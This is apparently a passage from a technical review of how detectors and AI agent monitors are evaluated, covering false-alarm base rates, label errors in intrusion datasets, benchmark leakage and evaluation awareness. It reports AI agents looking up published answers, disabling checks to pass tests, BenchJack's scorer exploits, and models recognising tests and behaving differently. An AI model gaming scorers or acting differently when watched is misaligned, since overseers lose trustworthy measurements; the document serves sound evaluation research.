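If the detector catches only 70% of intrusions, precision falls to 58%. But if the false-alarm rate rises to 1 in 1,000, precision falls to about 2%, even if the detector catches every intrusion. The false-alarm rate therefore limits the detector's usefulness much more than the detection rate does.

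Axelsson thought that a security officer would soon ignore a detector if half its alarms were false. He based this on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants, since nobody had run such experiments in intrusion detection. The published anomaly detectors he examined had false-alarm rates at least ten times higher than his requirement. The best system in the 1998 DARPA evaluation came close to meeting it, but he questioned whether its false-alarm rate would hold outside the simulation. He acknowledged that the attack rate he used was also an assumption.

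With attacks this rare, a record that sets off no alarm is almost certainly harmless. The detector adds little to that certainty, since even a program that never raised an alarm would classify 99.998% of the records correctly.

### The mix of attacks and the unit of counting

A single detection rate can also mislead when the test contains the wrong mix of attacks. The 1998 data contained 114 attempts by ordinary users to gain administrator rights, 34 break-ins from outside, 99 denial-of-service attacks and 64 probes. McHugh called this mix unrealistic because probes were by far the most common type in practice. He doubted that an overall detection rate based on it would hold in the field.

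A detector that catches 90% of probes and 20% of other attacks would catch 34% of the attacks in the 1998 mix, but 83% if nine in ten attacks were probes. A detector that catches 20% of probes and 90% of other attacks would fall from 76% to 27%. The wrong mix can therefore make a detector look better or worse than it is, depending on which attacks it catches best.

McHugh also objected that the laboratory had not settled what it was counting, which left it unclear what DARPA's target false-alarm rate of 0.1% was a percentage of. A detector that looks for patterns in single packets makes a decision about every packet, while one that follows whole connections decides once per session. McHugh argued that each detector's rate should use the unit on which it bases its decisions. If a detector makes a million decisions a day and one in 50,000 involves an intrusion, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% means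 about 1,000 false alarms a day and at most 20 true ones.

The laboratory's later ROC curves showed false alarms per day, which avoids the question. McHugh traced this practice to wordspotting research, where a military customer had found that users could cope with only so many alarms. The figure helps with planning an operator's workload, but it depends on the traffic rate, so anyone could change it by altering the timestamps in the recording, without changing the detector. McHugh suggested that evaluators concerned with workload should count all alarms, true and false, and state the traffic rate.

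McHugh also had doubts about the curves. Many detectors answered only yes or no, which gives a single point on the graph. For 1999 the laboratory asked for graded scores, and suggested that a detector could report 0.5 once it had recognised half the steps of an attack. He thought this was wrong, because a confidence score should reflect how often similar evidence has turned out to be an attack, and nobody had that information. Likewise, an AI monitor's suspicion score of 0.5 doesn't mean a 50% chance of an attack unless someone has checked that about half the cases with that score are attacks.

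The unit matters just as much for AI monitors, since some classify each tool call and others classify whole sessions. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless calls, and its errors are independent. In a harmless session of 50 calls, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99<sup>50</sup>, or 39%. False alarms can add up this way in Meta's AlignmentCheck, which flags a session if it flags any step. A false-alarm rate of 1% could describe a very good monitor or a nearly useless one, depending on whether it is measured per session or per call.

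### Agent monitors at a 2% attack rate

Abbasi and colleagues found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the samples in published tests of agent monitors. None of the eleven evaluations they examined varied that share. In their own study of hijacked agents, they calculated precision at attack rates from 1% to 10%. These rates are assumptions because nobody knows what share of real sessions attackers hijack, but the researchers expect it to be small.

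Their combined model of tool counts and behaviour had an AUROC of 0.879 on AgentDrift. At a threshold fixed in training, it caught 77.1% of attacks and flagged 19.2% of harmless traces. For 1,000 sessions with an attack rate of 2%, the calculation is:

- true alarms: 20 × 0.771 = 15.4
- false alarms: 980 × 0.192 = 188.2
- precision: 15.4 / (15.4 + 188.2) = 0.076

The model thus raises about 12 false alarms for each true one. In the test set, where half the traces were attacks, about 80% of its alarms were true. The same calculation for other monitors and attack rates gives:

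| Monitor and benchmark | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Precision, 50% attacks | Precision, 10% | Precision, 2% | Precision, 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Combined model, AgentDrift | 77.1% | 19.2% | 80% | 31% | 7.6% | 0.4% |
| Sequence model, AgentDrift | 68.2% | 4.5% | 94% | 63% | 24% | 1.5% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama, AgentDojo | 90.0% | 17.3% | 84% | 37% | 9.6% | 0.5% |
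| AlignmentCheck with Claude, AgentDojo | 88.3% | 3.8% | 96% | 72% | 32% | 2.3% |

For at least half of the alarms to be true at a 2% attack rate, the combined model's false-alarm rate would have to be 1.6% or less, about a twelfth of its actual rate.

AUROC is a poor guide to how well a detector works when attacks are rare, because it takes every threshold into account, including many that would produce far too many false alarms to be useful. The sequence model's AUROC of 0.936 is only slightly higher than the combined model's, but its precision at 2% is three times as high.

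The false-alarm rate also depends on the kind of harmless activity in the test. The combined model flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless traces but 38.7% of hard negatives, which are harmless traces that resemble attacks. Hard negatives made up 27% of the harmless test traces. At an attack rate of 2%, precision would be 0.117 if all harmless sessions were ordinary and 0.039 if all were hard negatives. A company therefore needs to know both how often attackers succeed and how often its agents' legitimate work looks suspicious.

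AlignmentCheck's results also depended on the benchmark. With Claude as its language model, its precision at 2% was 0.32 on AgentDojo (95% interval 0.20 to 0.59) but 0.054 on AgentDrift. The AgentDojo interval is wide partly because the figure is based on only 392 harmless traces.

### When balanced tests and low precision are acceptable

A test with many attacks is a sensible way to compare monitors if it reports both the miss rate and the false alarm rate. The miss rate is measured only on attack sessions and the false alarm rate only on benign ones, so neither depends on the share of attacks in the test, and nor does AUROC. Precision and F1 do, so results reported only in those figures are hard to apply where the share of attacks is different.

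Balanced tests also use data more efficiently. The AgentDrift test set contains 831 attacks, and the researchers would have needed more than 40,000 harmless traces to lower their share to 2%. In an earlier version of the study, Abbasi and colleagues instead discarded attacks until they reached the desired share. This made the uncertainty interval for the combined model 2.46 times as wide as when they kept all the attacks and adjusted for the attack rate mathematically. But the adjustment is valid only if attacks and harmless sessions in actual use resemble those in the test.

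According to McHugh, critics of Axelsson argued that a detector can, with little computation, discard traffic that could not contain an attack, such as packets of irrelevant protocols, before it analyses the rest. This leaves far fewer cases to judge, so a higher false-alarm rate becomes tolerable. McHugh partly agreed, since such screening could be almost perfectly accurate, but he thought it made the choice of unit even more important.

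Automated review can also remove false alarms after a monitor has raised them. *SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI agent that investigates security alerts at Amazon Web Services. Its 794 test cases are variations of 129 patterns from the company's incident records, replayed in controlled cloud environments. Of these cases, 475 are attacks and 319 are harmless events that look suspicious.

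The DARPA evaluation had similar numbers of each type of attack, but Begimher and colleagues say their mix of incident types follows the company's records. They also say their 40% share of false alarms approximates the share among production alerts. This share covers only activity that has already set off an alert, so we can't infer from it what share of all activity is hostile. The match to production is also weaker than the figure suggests, because the team sometimes turned a recorded false alarm into a real attack by replaying hostile actions in the same environment.

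The agent recognised 97.1% of the attacks and dismissed 73.4% of the false alarms, though the paper's results by category imply that it dismissed closer to 69%. According to the company's operational data, human analysts typically recognise 85% to 90% of attacks and dismiss 70% to 80% of false alarms.

Suppose the agent did equally well on the combined model's alerts. Of the 204 alerts per 1,000 sessions, it would forward 15 true and 50 false ones, leaving an analyst 65 to read. Precision would rise from 7.6% to 23%. This is only an illustration, because the agent investigates cloud incidents and nobody has tested it on hijacked AI agents.

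Running the same reviewer again would probably help much less. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings of an item by the same model were equivalent to only between one and two independent ratings, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. Review also cannot recover the 23% of attacks that the combined model missed.

How much low precision matters also depends on what an alarm triggers. If an alarm sends a finished session to a cheap reviewer, many false alarms may be acceptable. If the combined model stopped the agent at every alarm, it would interrupt almost one in five harmless sessions.

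### When no run shows misbehaviour

Rare events cause a different problem in tests of the agent itself. An agent may complete every run without misbehaving, but this doesn't mean it never will. If it misbehaves in a share *p* of runs, and the runs are independent, the probability of seeing no misbehaviour in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The largest *p* that would still produce a clean result at least 5% of the time satisfies

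(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If an agent completes 300 independent runs without misbehaving, testers can say with 95% confidence that its rate of misbehaviour under those conditions is below about 1%, the upper limit of a one-sided confidence interval. At a rate of 1%, it would still misbehave about 10,000 times in a million sessions.

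Medical researchers use the same "rule of three" for side effects that do not appear in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. The rule gives only an upper limit, so the true rate may be much lower.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the rule to AI safety tests. No harmful responses to 520 prompts gives an upper limit of 0.57%, or one in 174, and none in 2,100 gives 0.14%. Kaur also calculates how often an unsafe model would pass by luck:

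| True rate of harm | Chance of a clean result in 520 trials | In 2,100 trials | In 10,000 trials |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 59% | 12% | under 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 95% | 81% | 37% |

Clean results are therefore good evidence against common misbehaviour but weak evidence against rare misbehaviour. If testers want to know whether a model misbehaves in 1% or 0.5% of trials, a clean result in 520 trials shifts the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of about 14. For rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.3. Kaur argues that larger benchmarks won't solve this problem for the rarest categories, and that developers need other kinds of evidence.

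The word-frequency model raised no false alarms on AgentDrift's 825 harmless traces, but by the same rule its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3/825, or 0.36%. At that rate, if one session in 1,000 were an attack, its precision would fall to about 17%.

Misbehaviour may also go unnoticed. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises researchers who see no side effects in a trial to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for them. If the scoring program catches only a share *s* of misbehaviour, the upper limit becomes 3/(*ns*), so missing half the cases doubles the limit.

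A clean result is also uninformative if the test would rarely provoke misbehaviour even in an unsafe model. Kaur recommends checking this with a positive control, a model already known to have the dangerous ability or tendency. If a testing procedure produces harmful behaviour from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, a single clean result multiplies the odds that the model is acceptable by nine. If the procedure instead produces harmful behaviour from 85% of acceptable models, the factor is only 1.5. The same reasoning applies to alarms, where a high detection rate means little without a low false-alarm rate.

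### Why repeating one scenario adds little

The 3/*n* rule requires independent runs. Repeated runs of one scenario share the same instructions, tools and temptation, so an agent that behaves well once will probably do so again. The usual correction replaces *n* with a smaller effective number,

*n*<sub>eff</sub> = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*),

where *m* is the number of runs per scenario and *ρ* is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. If *ρ* is 0, every run counts in full. If it is 1, all the runs of a scenario together count as one.

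Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured this correlation by having 16 models attempt 99 programming problems five times each. On average, a model got the same result on all five runs for about 80% of the problems. The median correlation was 0.744, so by the formula above, five runs of a problem gave about as much information as 1.3 independent ones. For the median model, even endless repetition would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14%. The models gave single answers, generated with little randomness, so agents may vary more from run to run over a long task.

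*Instrumental Choices*, the test of forbidden shortcuts, shows how much this could matter, because its 168 runs per model covered only seven tasks. If a model never took a shortcut and all its runs were independent, the upper limit on its shortcut rate would be 1.8%. But if its behaviour depended entirely on the task, the 168 runs would count as only seven trials, and the exact limit would be 35%. The right limit is probably somewhere in between.

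Reports don't always give enough information to make the correction. Kaur describes a test in which Anthropic drew five responses from Claude 2 to each of 328 prompts. For four prompts (1.2%), at least one response was more harmful than a standard refusal. Users receive individual responses, but the report did not state how many of the 1,640 were harmful. McHugh's question about the unit of counting applies here too. It also applies to attacks by human testers, since an expert who adapts each of 100 attempts to the previous one has carried out one trial rather than 100.

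The effective number can't be calculated from the results of only one scenario. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) points out that a sample from a single source contains no information about how much results differ between sources. Repeating that scenario gives a more precise estimate of how the agent behaves in it, but can't show whether the agent would behave differently in another.

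Suppose an agent always misbehaves when it finds a colleague's password, and it finds one in 2% of real sessions. Testers could run a scenario without a password 3,000 times, see no misbehaviour and correctly conclude that the rate in that scenario is below 0.1%. The rate in real sessions would still be 2%. In a random sample of 300 real sessions, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour would be only about 0.2% (0.98<sup>300</sup>).

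Testers therefore need a reason to think that the two settings are linked before they apply a clean result to deployment. If the test scenarios tempt the agent more strongly than real work does, for example, the rate of misbehaviour should be lower in deployment. But this has to hold for the kinds of situation that arise there, and a scenario that is very tempting in one way can still omit whatever would cause trouble. Varying the scenarios makes such gaps less likely. Sampling real sessions, as OpenAI has done to measure misbehaviour in production, removes the need to guess which situations occur.

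## Leaked answers and wrong labels

These calculations mostly take the labels for granted. A detection rate means little if some of the sessions marked as attacks contain no attack. A system may also produce the right answer without the ability that the test is meant to measure, because the test gives the answer away. Researchers call this leakage. It can happen in several ways:

- The same record appears in the training data and the test data, so a detector can remember it instead of recognising an attack.
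- Metadata such as the date of a session helps to reveal the label, as it did in the dataset that Roy and Minu studied.
- The solution is within the agent's reach, on a website or in a file that someone left in the sandbox.

A faulty scorer has much the same effect because it gives credit for something other than doing the task. The main problems in intrusion datasets are duplicates and revealing metadata, while those in agent benchmarks are answers the agent can reach and faulty scorers.

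### Duplicate records in KDD Cup 99

KDD Cup 99 was for years the most widely used dataset for testing anomaly detectors. It condenses the 1998 DARPA traffic into one record of 41 features per connection. In *A Detailed Analysis of the KDD CUP 99 Data Set*, Tavallaee, Bagheri and colleagues (2009) thought these features were free of the artifacts that the traffic generator left in the original packets. But they found that most of the records were duplicates.

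| File | Records | Distinct records | Repeats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training, attacks | 3,925,650 | 262,178 | 93% |
| Training, normal | 972,781 | 812,814 | 16% |
| Test, attacks | 250,436 | 29,378 | 88% |
| Test, normal | 60,591 | 47,911 | 21% |

These figures count repeats within each file, but many papers drew both training and test samples from the training file, where each distinct attack record has 15 copies on average. Splitting such a file in half at random would put all 15 copies of a record on the same side only once in 16,384 splits.

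Tavallaee and colleagues tested how hard the records were to classify by training seven standard learning methods on three samples each. All 21 classifiers correctly labeled the same 98% of the training records and 87% of the test records, which leaves little room for a better method to stand out. Repeated records explain only part of this, because the shares are still 94% and 83% when each distinct record is counted once.

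Repeated records can also lower a score. One of the seven methods, a support vector machine, classified only 65% of the test file correctly, largely because it misclassified one very common record. Tavallaee and colleagues then built a new dataset, NSL-KDD, without the repeats and with a larger share of difficult records. The support vector machine was the only method that did better on the new test set.

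### Wrong labels in CIC-IDS-2017

CIC-IDS-2017, the dataset in which the TTL separated attacks from harmless traffic, also has many wrong labels. *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset* (Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen, 2021) traced them to how the dataset's makers processed the traffic.

The dataset summarises traffic as flows, each supposed to cover one connection. The program that built the flows ended each one at the first FIN packet. A FIN packet means only that one side has finished sending, so a few packets usually follow it. The program put these in a separate flow with the same label as the connection. Such fragments make up 25.9% of the dataset.

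The makers also labelled flows by address and time, so any flow between an attacker and a victim during an attack counted as an attack. In many of these flows, the attacker sent no data. After Engelen and colleagues rejoined the fragments, only 151 of 1,365 flows in the web password-guessing class contained data from the attacker. In the botnet class (a botnet is a group of hijacked machines under one controller), only 738 of 2,208 did, because the controller had rejected about two in three connections. Engelen and colleagues relabelled the empty flows as "Attempted" and counted them as harmless when they retrained a standard classifier.

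| Class | F1, original data | F1, fragments rejoined | F1, empty flows relabelled as well |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Botnet | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.99 |
| Web password guessing | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| Cross-site scripting | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| Average over all classes, weighted by size | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

In these classes the wrong labels had made the classifier look worse than it was. This didn't show in the average because harmless flows and large flooding attacks dominate it. The corrected score of 0.79 is uncertain because it comes from about seven test flows. Part of the rise to 0.99 may come from a new shortcut. In the original data the classifier had learned to recognise botnet traffic by its refused connections, and after the relabelling the absence of refusals became an important sign of a botnet.

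A label can also reflect what the attacker intended even though the attack failed. About 158,000 flows come from Hulk, a tool meant to exhaust a web server by keeping connections open. The version in the dataset asked the server to close them, which made the attack ineffective. The classifier still recognised Hulk with an F1 of 0.99, but it had learned what the tool's traffic looks like only from attacks that didn't work.

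Lanvin and colleagues (2022), in *Errors in the CICIDS2017 dataset*, also reported duplicated and misordered packets and unlabelled attacks in the same dataset. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) describes the effect of these errors on detection scores as substantial. The data are also repetitive. After that paper removed exact duplicates and flows with conflicting labels from a corrected release, 7,695 port scans remained, compared with about 159,000 in Engelen and colleagues' version.

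CIC-IDS-2017 now has several repaired versions. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025), a survey, lists one made by fixing the original flow-building program and another made by replacing it. Two papers that report results on CIC-IDS-2017 may therefore have used different data.

### Six faults in seven datasets

Robert Flood, Gints Engelen, David Aspinall and others looked for such problems more widely in their 2024 paper "Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets". They examined seven popular datasets and more than 65 classes of attack, and found six recurring faults. Flood (2025) describes the work in full in *Enhancing Trust in NIDS*.

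| Fault | What goes wrong | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Poor data diversity | A tool repeats almost the same attack | All denial-of-service attacks in CIC-IDS-2017 hit one web page |
| Highly dependent features | A feature unrelated to the attack reveals the label | Attacks in CSE-CIC-IDS2018 fall within short periods |
| Unclear ground truth | Background activity counts as part of an attack | Routine look-ups of internet names make up 55% of the working flows in ToN_IoT's denial-of-service class |
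| Wrong labels | The label contradicts what happened | CSE-CIC-IDS2018 marks whole stages of a break-in as harmless |
| Traffic collapse | The attack fails and leaves near-identical flows | Password guessing in CSE-CIC-IDS2018 targets a closed port |
| Artificial diversity | Network faults make similar flows look different | Machines in Bot-IoT resend over 34% of packets, when 3% is normally the upper limit |

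The first five faults mostly make detection look easier or more reliable than it is, though wrong labels can also make it look harder or less reliable, as happened with the botnet scores. Artificial diversity makes a simple task look hard, so researchers may conclude that they need a complex model.

The team measured how these flaws affected the results of published methods. LUCID, a neural network for detecting flooding attacks, takes 100 values per flow and had an F1 of 0.997 on CIC-IDS-2017. A simple classifier with three values did equally well. Another method, tested on the dataset UNSW-NB15, adapts a detector to a new type of attack from 100 examples. It beat a plain neural network by about six percentage points on the original data. After the team removed suspicious features and flows that appeared under several attack labels, the difference fell to 1.5 points, and the plain network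 scored higher when trained for longer.

The most striking case is CADE, which flags attacks of a type that was absent from its training data. Its makers had left the time of each flow among its inputs. Flood and Engelen reran it with and without the time, on the original data and on a corrected version:

| Unseen attack | Original, with time | Original, without time | Corrected, with time | Corrected, without time |
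| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Infiltration | 0.9999 | 0.0537 | 0.9929 | 0.9964 |
| SSH password guessing | 0.8687 | 0.1214 | 0.4968 | 0.0 |
| Hulk | 0.9997 | 0.7614 | 0.9988 | 0.9987 |

On corrected data, CADE detects infiltration just as well without the time as with it. On the original data, its F1 for infiltration collapses without the time, so the leaked information had been making up for bad labels. For password guessing, CADE detects nothing once the data is corrected and the time is removed. A high score on the original data could therefore come from a method that works or from one that doesn't.

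Flood chose these four case studies (the fourth concerns a way of evading detectors) from work the team came across early, and calls the sample too small to be rigorous. The team also reviewed 38 papers that use the datasets, most of them from leading conferences. Almost all used mislabelled or unclear data, and none mentioned that some of the attacks had failed. The 2026 review *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection* links the six faults to poor results on working networks. The case studies don't establish this link, since they measured scores on the benchmark data.

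### Agents that look up the answer

An agent can search for leaked answers, while a detector can exploit only what is in its input. In November 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported that it had searched its own evaluation records for cheating. A language model flagged suspicious runs, and people checked the apparent successes.

One of the benchmarks was Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles from past hacking competitions. An agent solves each puzzle by finding a secret string. Competitors had published solutions to many of the puzzles online. CAISI identified three cases in which GPT-5 solved a puzzle by finding such a solution, and one in which o3 did. Agents had also found a secret string in a configuration file, where someone had left it by accident.

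SWE-bench Verified asks agents to fix old bugs in open-source software, and later versions of the software contain the fix. In 2 of 498 tasks, o3 read a later version and then passed. In 5 tasks, o4-mini passed the tests without properly fixing the bug, for example by disabling a check. These cases added at most 0.4 percentage points to o3's score and 1.0 to o4-mini's.

Attempts were much more common. Every model tried at least once to guess a Cybench string, though none succeeded. Only the newer and more capable models managed to look up Cybench solutions, so CAISI's low counts from 2025 may understate how often current agents succeed. CAISI also warns that its search may have missed cases.

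Leakage can matter far more for an individual result. IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model, had a published score of 81.4% on SWE-bench. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the software's recorded history. Without those answers, its score would be about 61%, although it might have solved some of those tasks without copying.

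### Scorers that accept the wrong thing

Wang and colleagues also built BenchJack, a system that directs a coding agent to look for ways to score well on a benchmark without doing its tasks. They ran it on ten popular agent benchmarks. It reported 219 flaws and reached near-perfect scores on nine of the ten without solving a single task. The researchers sort flaws into eight types and name the main ones that made each benchmark exploitable:

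| Type of flaw | Benchmarks where it was a main flaw |
| --- | --- |
| Agent and scorer share an environment | 4 |
| Scorer trusts output that the agent can influence | 4 |
| Reference answers are within the agent's reach | 2 |
| Scorer executes material from the agent | 2 |
| Text matching is too weak | 1 |
| Scoring rules have gaps | 1 |
| Agent's output can sway a judge model | 0 |
| Agent has unnecessary permissions | 0 |

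Four benchmarks appear in two rows. Most of the 219 flaws affect either one task or every task in a benchmark, and a single flaw that affects every task can make the whole score meaningless. The audit shows what an agent could gain if it set out to cheat, but not how often agents cheat in ordinary runs. CAISI's counts are better evidence of that.

Scorers also make mistakes when nobody is trying to fool them. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) assessed ten agent benchmarks, including four that BenchJack later audited (SWE-bench, MLE-bench, WebArena and OSWorld). In seven of the ten, a passing score didn't reliably mean that the agent had completed the task.

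These errors can overstate or understate an agent's ability. OSWorld tests agents on desktop software, and its browser section understated one agent's ability by 28 percentage points because websites had changed and 13 of the 46 tasks no longer worked.

Small scoring errors can change rankings substantially. The tests in SWE-bench Verified accept wrong repairs for about 5% of tasks, but correcting this changes 24% of the top 50 places, according to the same paper.

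### When doing nothing counts as success

TAU-bench tests customer-service agents. Some of its tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket when the airline's rules forbid it, and the agent should refuse. The scorer checks only that the database is unchanged, so an agent that returns an empty reply passes all of these tasks. They make up 38% of the airline section, where an agent based on GPT-4o scored 35%.

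Daniel Kang, who led the work, gave a newer comparison in the talk *AI Agent Benchmarks Are Broken* (Kang, 2025). According to the talk's written summary, the do-nothing agent beats o3-mini, but in the transcript the model it beats is o4-mini-high.

A score of 38% for an empty reply is absurd as a measure of ability but accurate as a measure of harm, since the agent changed nothing it should have left alone. The GPT-4o agent must have failed some of the impossible tasks, or it would have scored at least 38%. A safety test that counts only forbidden changes would correctly rank the do-nothing agent first, but that ranking would not show that the agent understands the rules.

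Leakage and lenient scoring thus have different consequences in the two kinds of test. In a capability test they usually inflate ability, and if the ability is hacking, they exaggerate the danger. In a safety test, a scorer that counts completed harm may credit an agent that merely failed. The measured rate is a product:

harm rate = share of runs with an attempt × share of attempts that succeed.

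Suppose one agent attempts a forbidden action in 20% of runs and succeeds in 10% of those attempts, so its harm rate is 2%. Another agent attempts it in only 10% of runs but succeeds in 90% of those attempts, so its harm rate is 9%. The first agent looks safer even though it tries twice as often, and if it were as skilled as the second, its harm rate would be 18%. Engelen and colleagues' "Attempted" label addresses the same problem by distinguishing what an attacker tried from what it achieved.

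A benchmark can also mislabel an agent's ordinary failures as compromises. Some of the planted texts in AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated workplaces, attempt a denial-of-service attack, which aims only to stop the agent from finishing the user's task. AgentDojo labels these runs compromised exactly when the agent doesn't complete that task. If an agent ignores the planted text but fails 30% of its tasks anyway, 30% of these runs will count as compromised. A run will also count as compromised if the agent notices the attack and stops to warn the user.

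A do-nothing agent would therefore fail every denial-of-service case and resist every attack that requires an action, such as a bank transfer. Neither result measures its judgement. Evaluators can correct for ordinary failure by running the same tasks without the planted text, as Nguyen and colleagues did, and comparing the two failure rates. The labels also affect monitors' scores, because a monitor that rightly finds nothing suspicious in a clumsy run would be scored as having missed an attack, which understates its detection rate.

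### What the remedies catch

Transcript review is the most direct way to find looked-up answers, and it can also reveal harmful attempts that failed. Reviewers can miss both, however, and Wang and colleagues cite several studies in which automated detectors of such cheating proved unreliable. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) suggests adding canaries, which are secret values in places that an honest agent has no reason to visit. If an agent reproduces a canary, it has gone somewhere it shouldn't, though it may still have cheated elsewhere if it reproduces none.

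A do-nothing baseline, the counterpart of Mahoney and Chan's naive detector, takes almost no effort to run and would have exposed the fault in TAU-bench at once. It can't reveal leaked answers, because it does nothing to find them. It will usually get a perfect safety score in a misbehaviour test, so evaluators also need to report how many tasks each agent completed and how often it reached the point where it could have done harm. Zhu, Jin and colleagues recommend an automatic solver as well, to show that the tasks are possible. Running one regularly would have caught the broken tasks in OSWorld.

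Held-out tasks protect against answers that a model has memorised or can find online, but they don't fix a faulty scorer. CAISI uses a partly private version of CVE-Bench, in which agents are supposed to exploit a known software weakness. Several models still passed without exploiting it, by producing the required effect on the server in another way. Private tasks also become outdated. Abdelnabi and colleagues propose keeping a stable set of tasks for comparisons over time and supplementing it with recent ones.

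For intrusion detectors, holding out a random sample of the same dataset does little to prevent leaked answers, because the sample contains near-copies of the training attacks. Flood recommends against taking training and test attacks from the same class of the same dataset.

Repairing a benchmark works best when its design is sound. Wang and colleagues had a coding agent patch the flaws that BenchJack had exploited, and almost all the original exploits stopped working. But when BenchJack searched again, only four of the patches had cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half. On four better-designed benchmarks, repeated rounds of searching and patching brought the share below 10%, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. The researchers concluded that a patch isn't enough when the agent and the scorer run in the same process, and that developers have to separate the two.

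## When the tested system recognises the test

The odd TTL in Lincoln Laboratory's attack packets helped detectors find the attacks but couldn't affect the attacks themselves. An AI agent can read the artifacts in its own test, such as a made-up web address or a user who writes like a language model, and may recognise the test from them. The artifacts then change the behaviour that the evaluators are trying to measure.

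Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. How much it distorts a result depends on four quantities. Let *a*<sub>T</sub> be the share of test sessions in which the agent thinks it is being tested, and *a*<sub>D</sub> the share of real sessions in which it wrongly thinks so. Let *q*<sub>1</sub> be its rate of misbehaviour when it suspects a test and *q*<sub>0</sub> the rate when it doesn't. If *q*<sub>0</sub> and *q*<sub>1</sub> are the same in both settings, then

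rate in real use − rate in the test = (*a*<sub>T</sub> − *a*<sub>D</sub>)(*q*<sub>0</sub> − *q*<sub>1</sub>).

Suppose an agent misbehaves in 2% of sessions when it suspects a test and in 10% when it doesn't. If it is suspicious in 60% of test sessions and 5% of real ones, it will misbehave in 5.2% of test sessions and 9.6% of real ones. The error disappears if the agent is equally suspicious in both settings, or if suspicion doesn't change its behaviour. If the agent instead behaves worse when it suspects a test, the test overstates the danger.

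Much of the recent work tries to lower *a*<sub>T</sub> by making tests more realistic. Whether that makes the results more accurate depends on *q*<sub>0</sub> and *q*<sub>1</sub>, which are harder to estimate.

### Cues from the environment and cues from the task

Many of the experiments use Petri, an open-source tool in which one model, the auditor, tests another. The auditor receives a short scenario description, called a seed instruction, then writes the user's messages and makes up the tools' replies, as the auditor in Gram did.

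Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) distinguishes two sources of suspicion in such audits. Environment cues include implausible users, contradictory tool replies and obviously planted bait. Task cues come from the scenario itself, such as the agent's unusual authority, sensitive information or conflicting goals. Evaluators can remove environment cues without changing what the test measures, but they often need task cues to tempt the agent. For example, they can't test whether an agent resists a shutdown without threatening to shut it down. Mahoney and Chan made a similar distinction between a stray TTL and a header value that the attacker has to forge.

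Anthropic tried to reduce the environment cues in two ways. A second model, the realism filter, checked each of the auditor's actions and sent implausible ones back for rewriting. Staff also revised the seed instructions by hand, adding names, places and background so that the auditor had less to invent. On Claude models, the two measures together cut the median rate of stated awareness by 47%. The filter alone cut it by 37% and the revised seeds alone by 22%.

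Most models misbehaved about as often as before. Several took fewer drastic steps on their own initiative, but Anthropic thinks this is probably because they missed the bait, which now came later and among more routine material. Similarly, some agents in *ClawsBench* never reached the planted text.

### Spoken and unspoken awareness

Evaluators usually measure test awareness by having a judge model read the agent's reasoning and flag any remark that the situation looks like a test. This method misses an agent that recognises the test but doesn't mention it in its reasoning.

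How often a model recognises a test and how often it says so unprompted can move in opposite directions. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of two Claude models by the AI Security Institute. When the institute asked the models after an interaction whether it had been a test, the detection rate was 12.5% for Opus 4.5 and 45.5% for the newer Opus 4.6. But the rate at which the models raised the possibility unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. A developer who tracked only unprompted mentions would have thought the problem was shrinking. Asking afterwards, however, may raise a suspicion that the model didn't have while it was working.

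A third option is to look for awareness of the test in the model's internal activations. To check whether this works, researchers need to know when a model has recognised a test, so Donnelly and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3.5-27B to put the sign § in its answer whenever it recognised one, without mentioning this in its reasoning. They trained it first on about 164,000 invented documents about a family of models that behave this way, then on edited examples of its own output. They used the sign as a label to test three families of tools that read activations. None could reliably predict from earlier activations whether the sign would appear.

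This result is discouraging, but it is weak evidence about agents, because the trained model mostly reacted to exam-style questions. It produced the sign on 99.7% of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and on almost none of the tasks in two agentic safety tests. Even when told in its instructions that it was being evaluated, it produced the sign in only 6.3% of cases on one agentic test and 0.4% on the other.

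Evidence is mixed on whether a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. Donnelly and colleagues review experiments in which researchers inserted thoughts about testing into a model's reasoning or removed them. These edits changed how often models took covert actions in one study, but had at most a small effect on the answers of open-weight models in another.

### The realism win rate

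Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, used a measure that doesn't rely on what the agent says about its situation. It works as follows:

1. Take the transcript of one test and a set of transcripts from real use.
2. Show a judge model the test transcript beside one of the real ones, and tell it that one of the two comes from a test.
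3. Ask it which of the two is more realistic.
4. Repeat this with every real transcript in the set.
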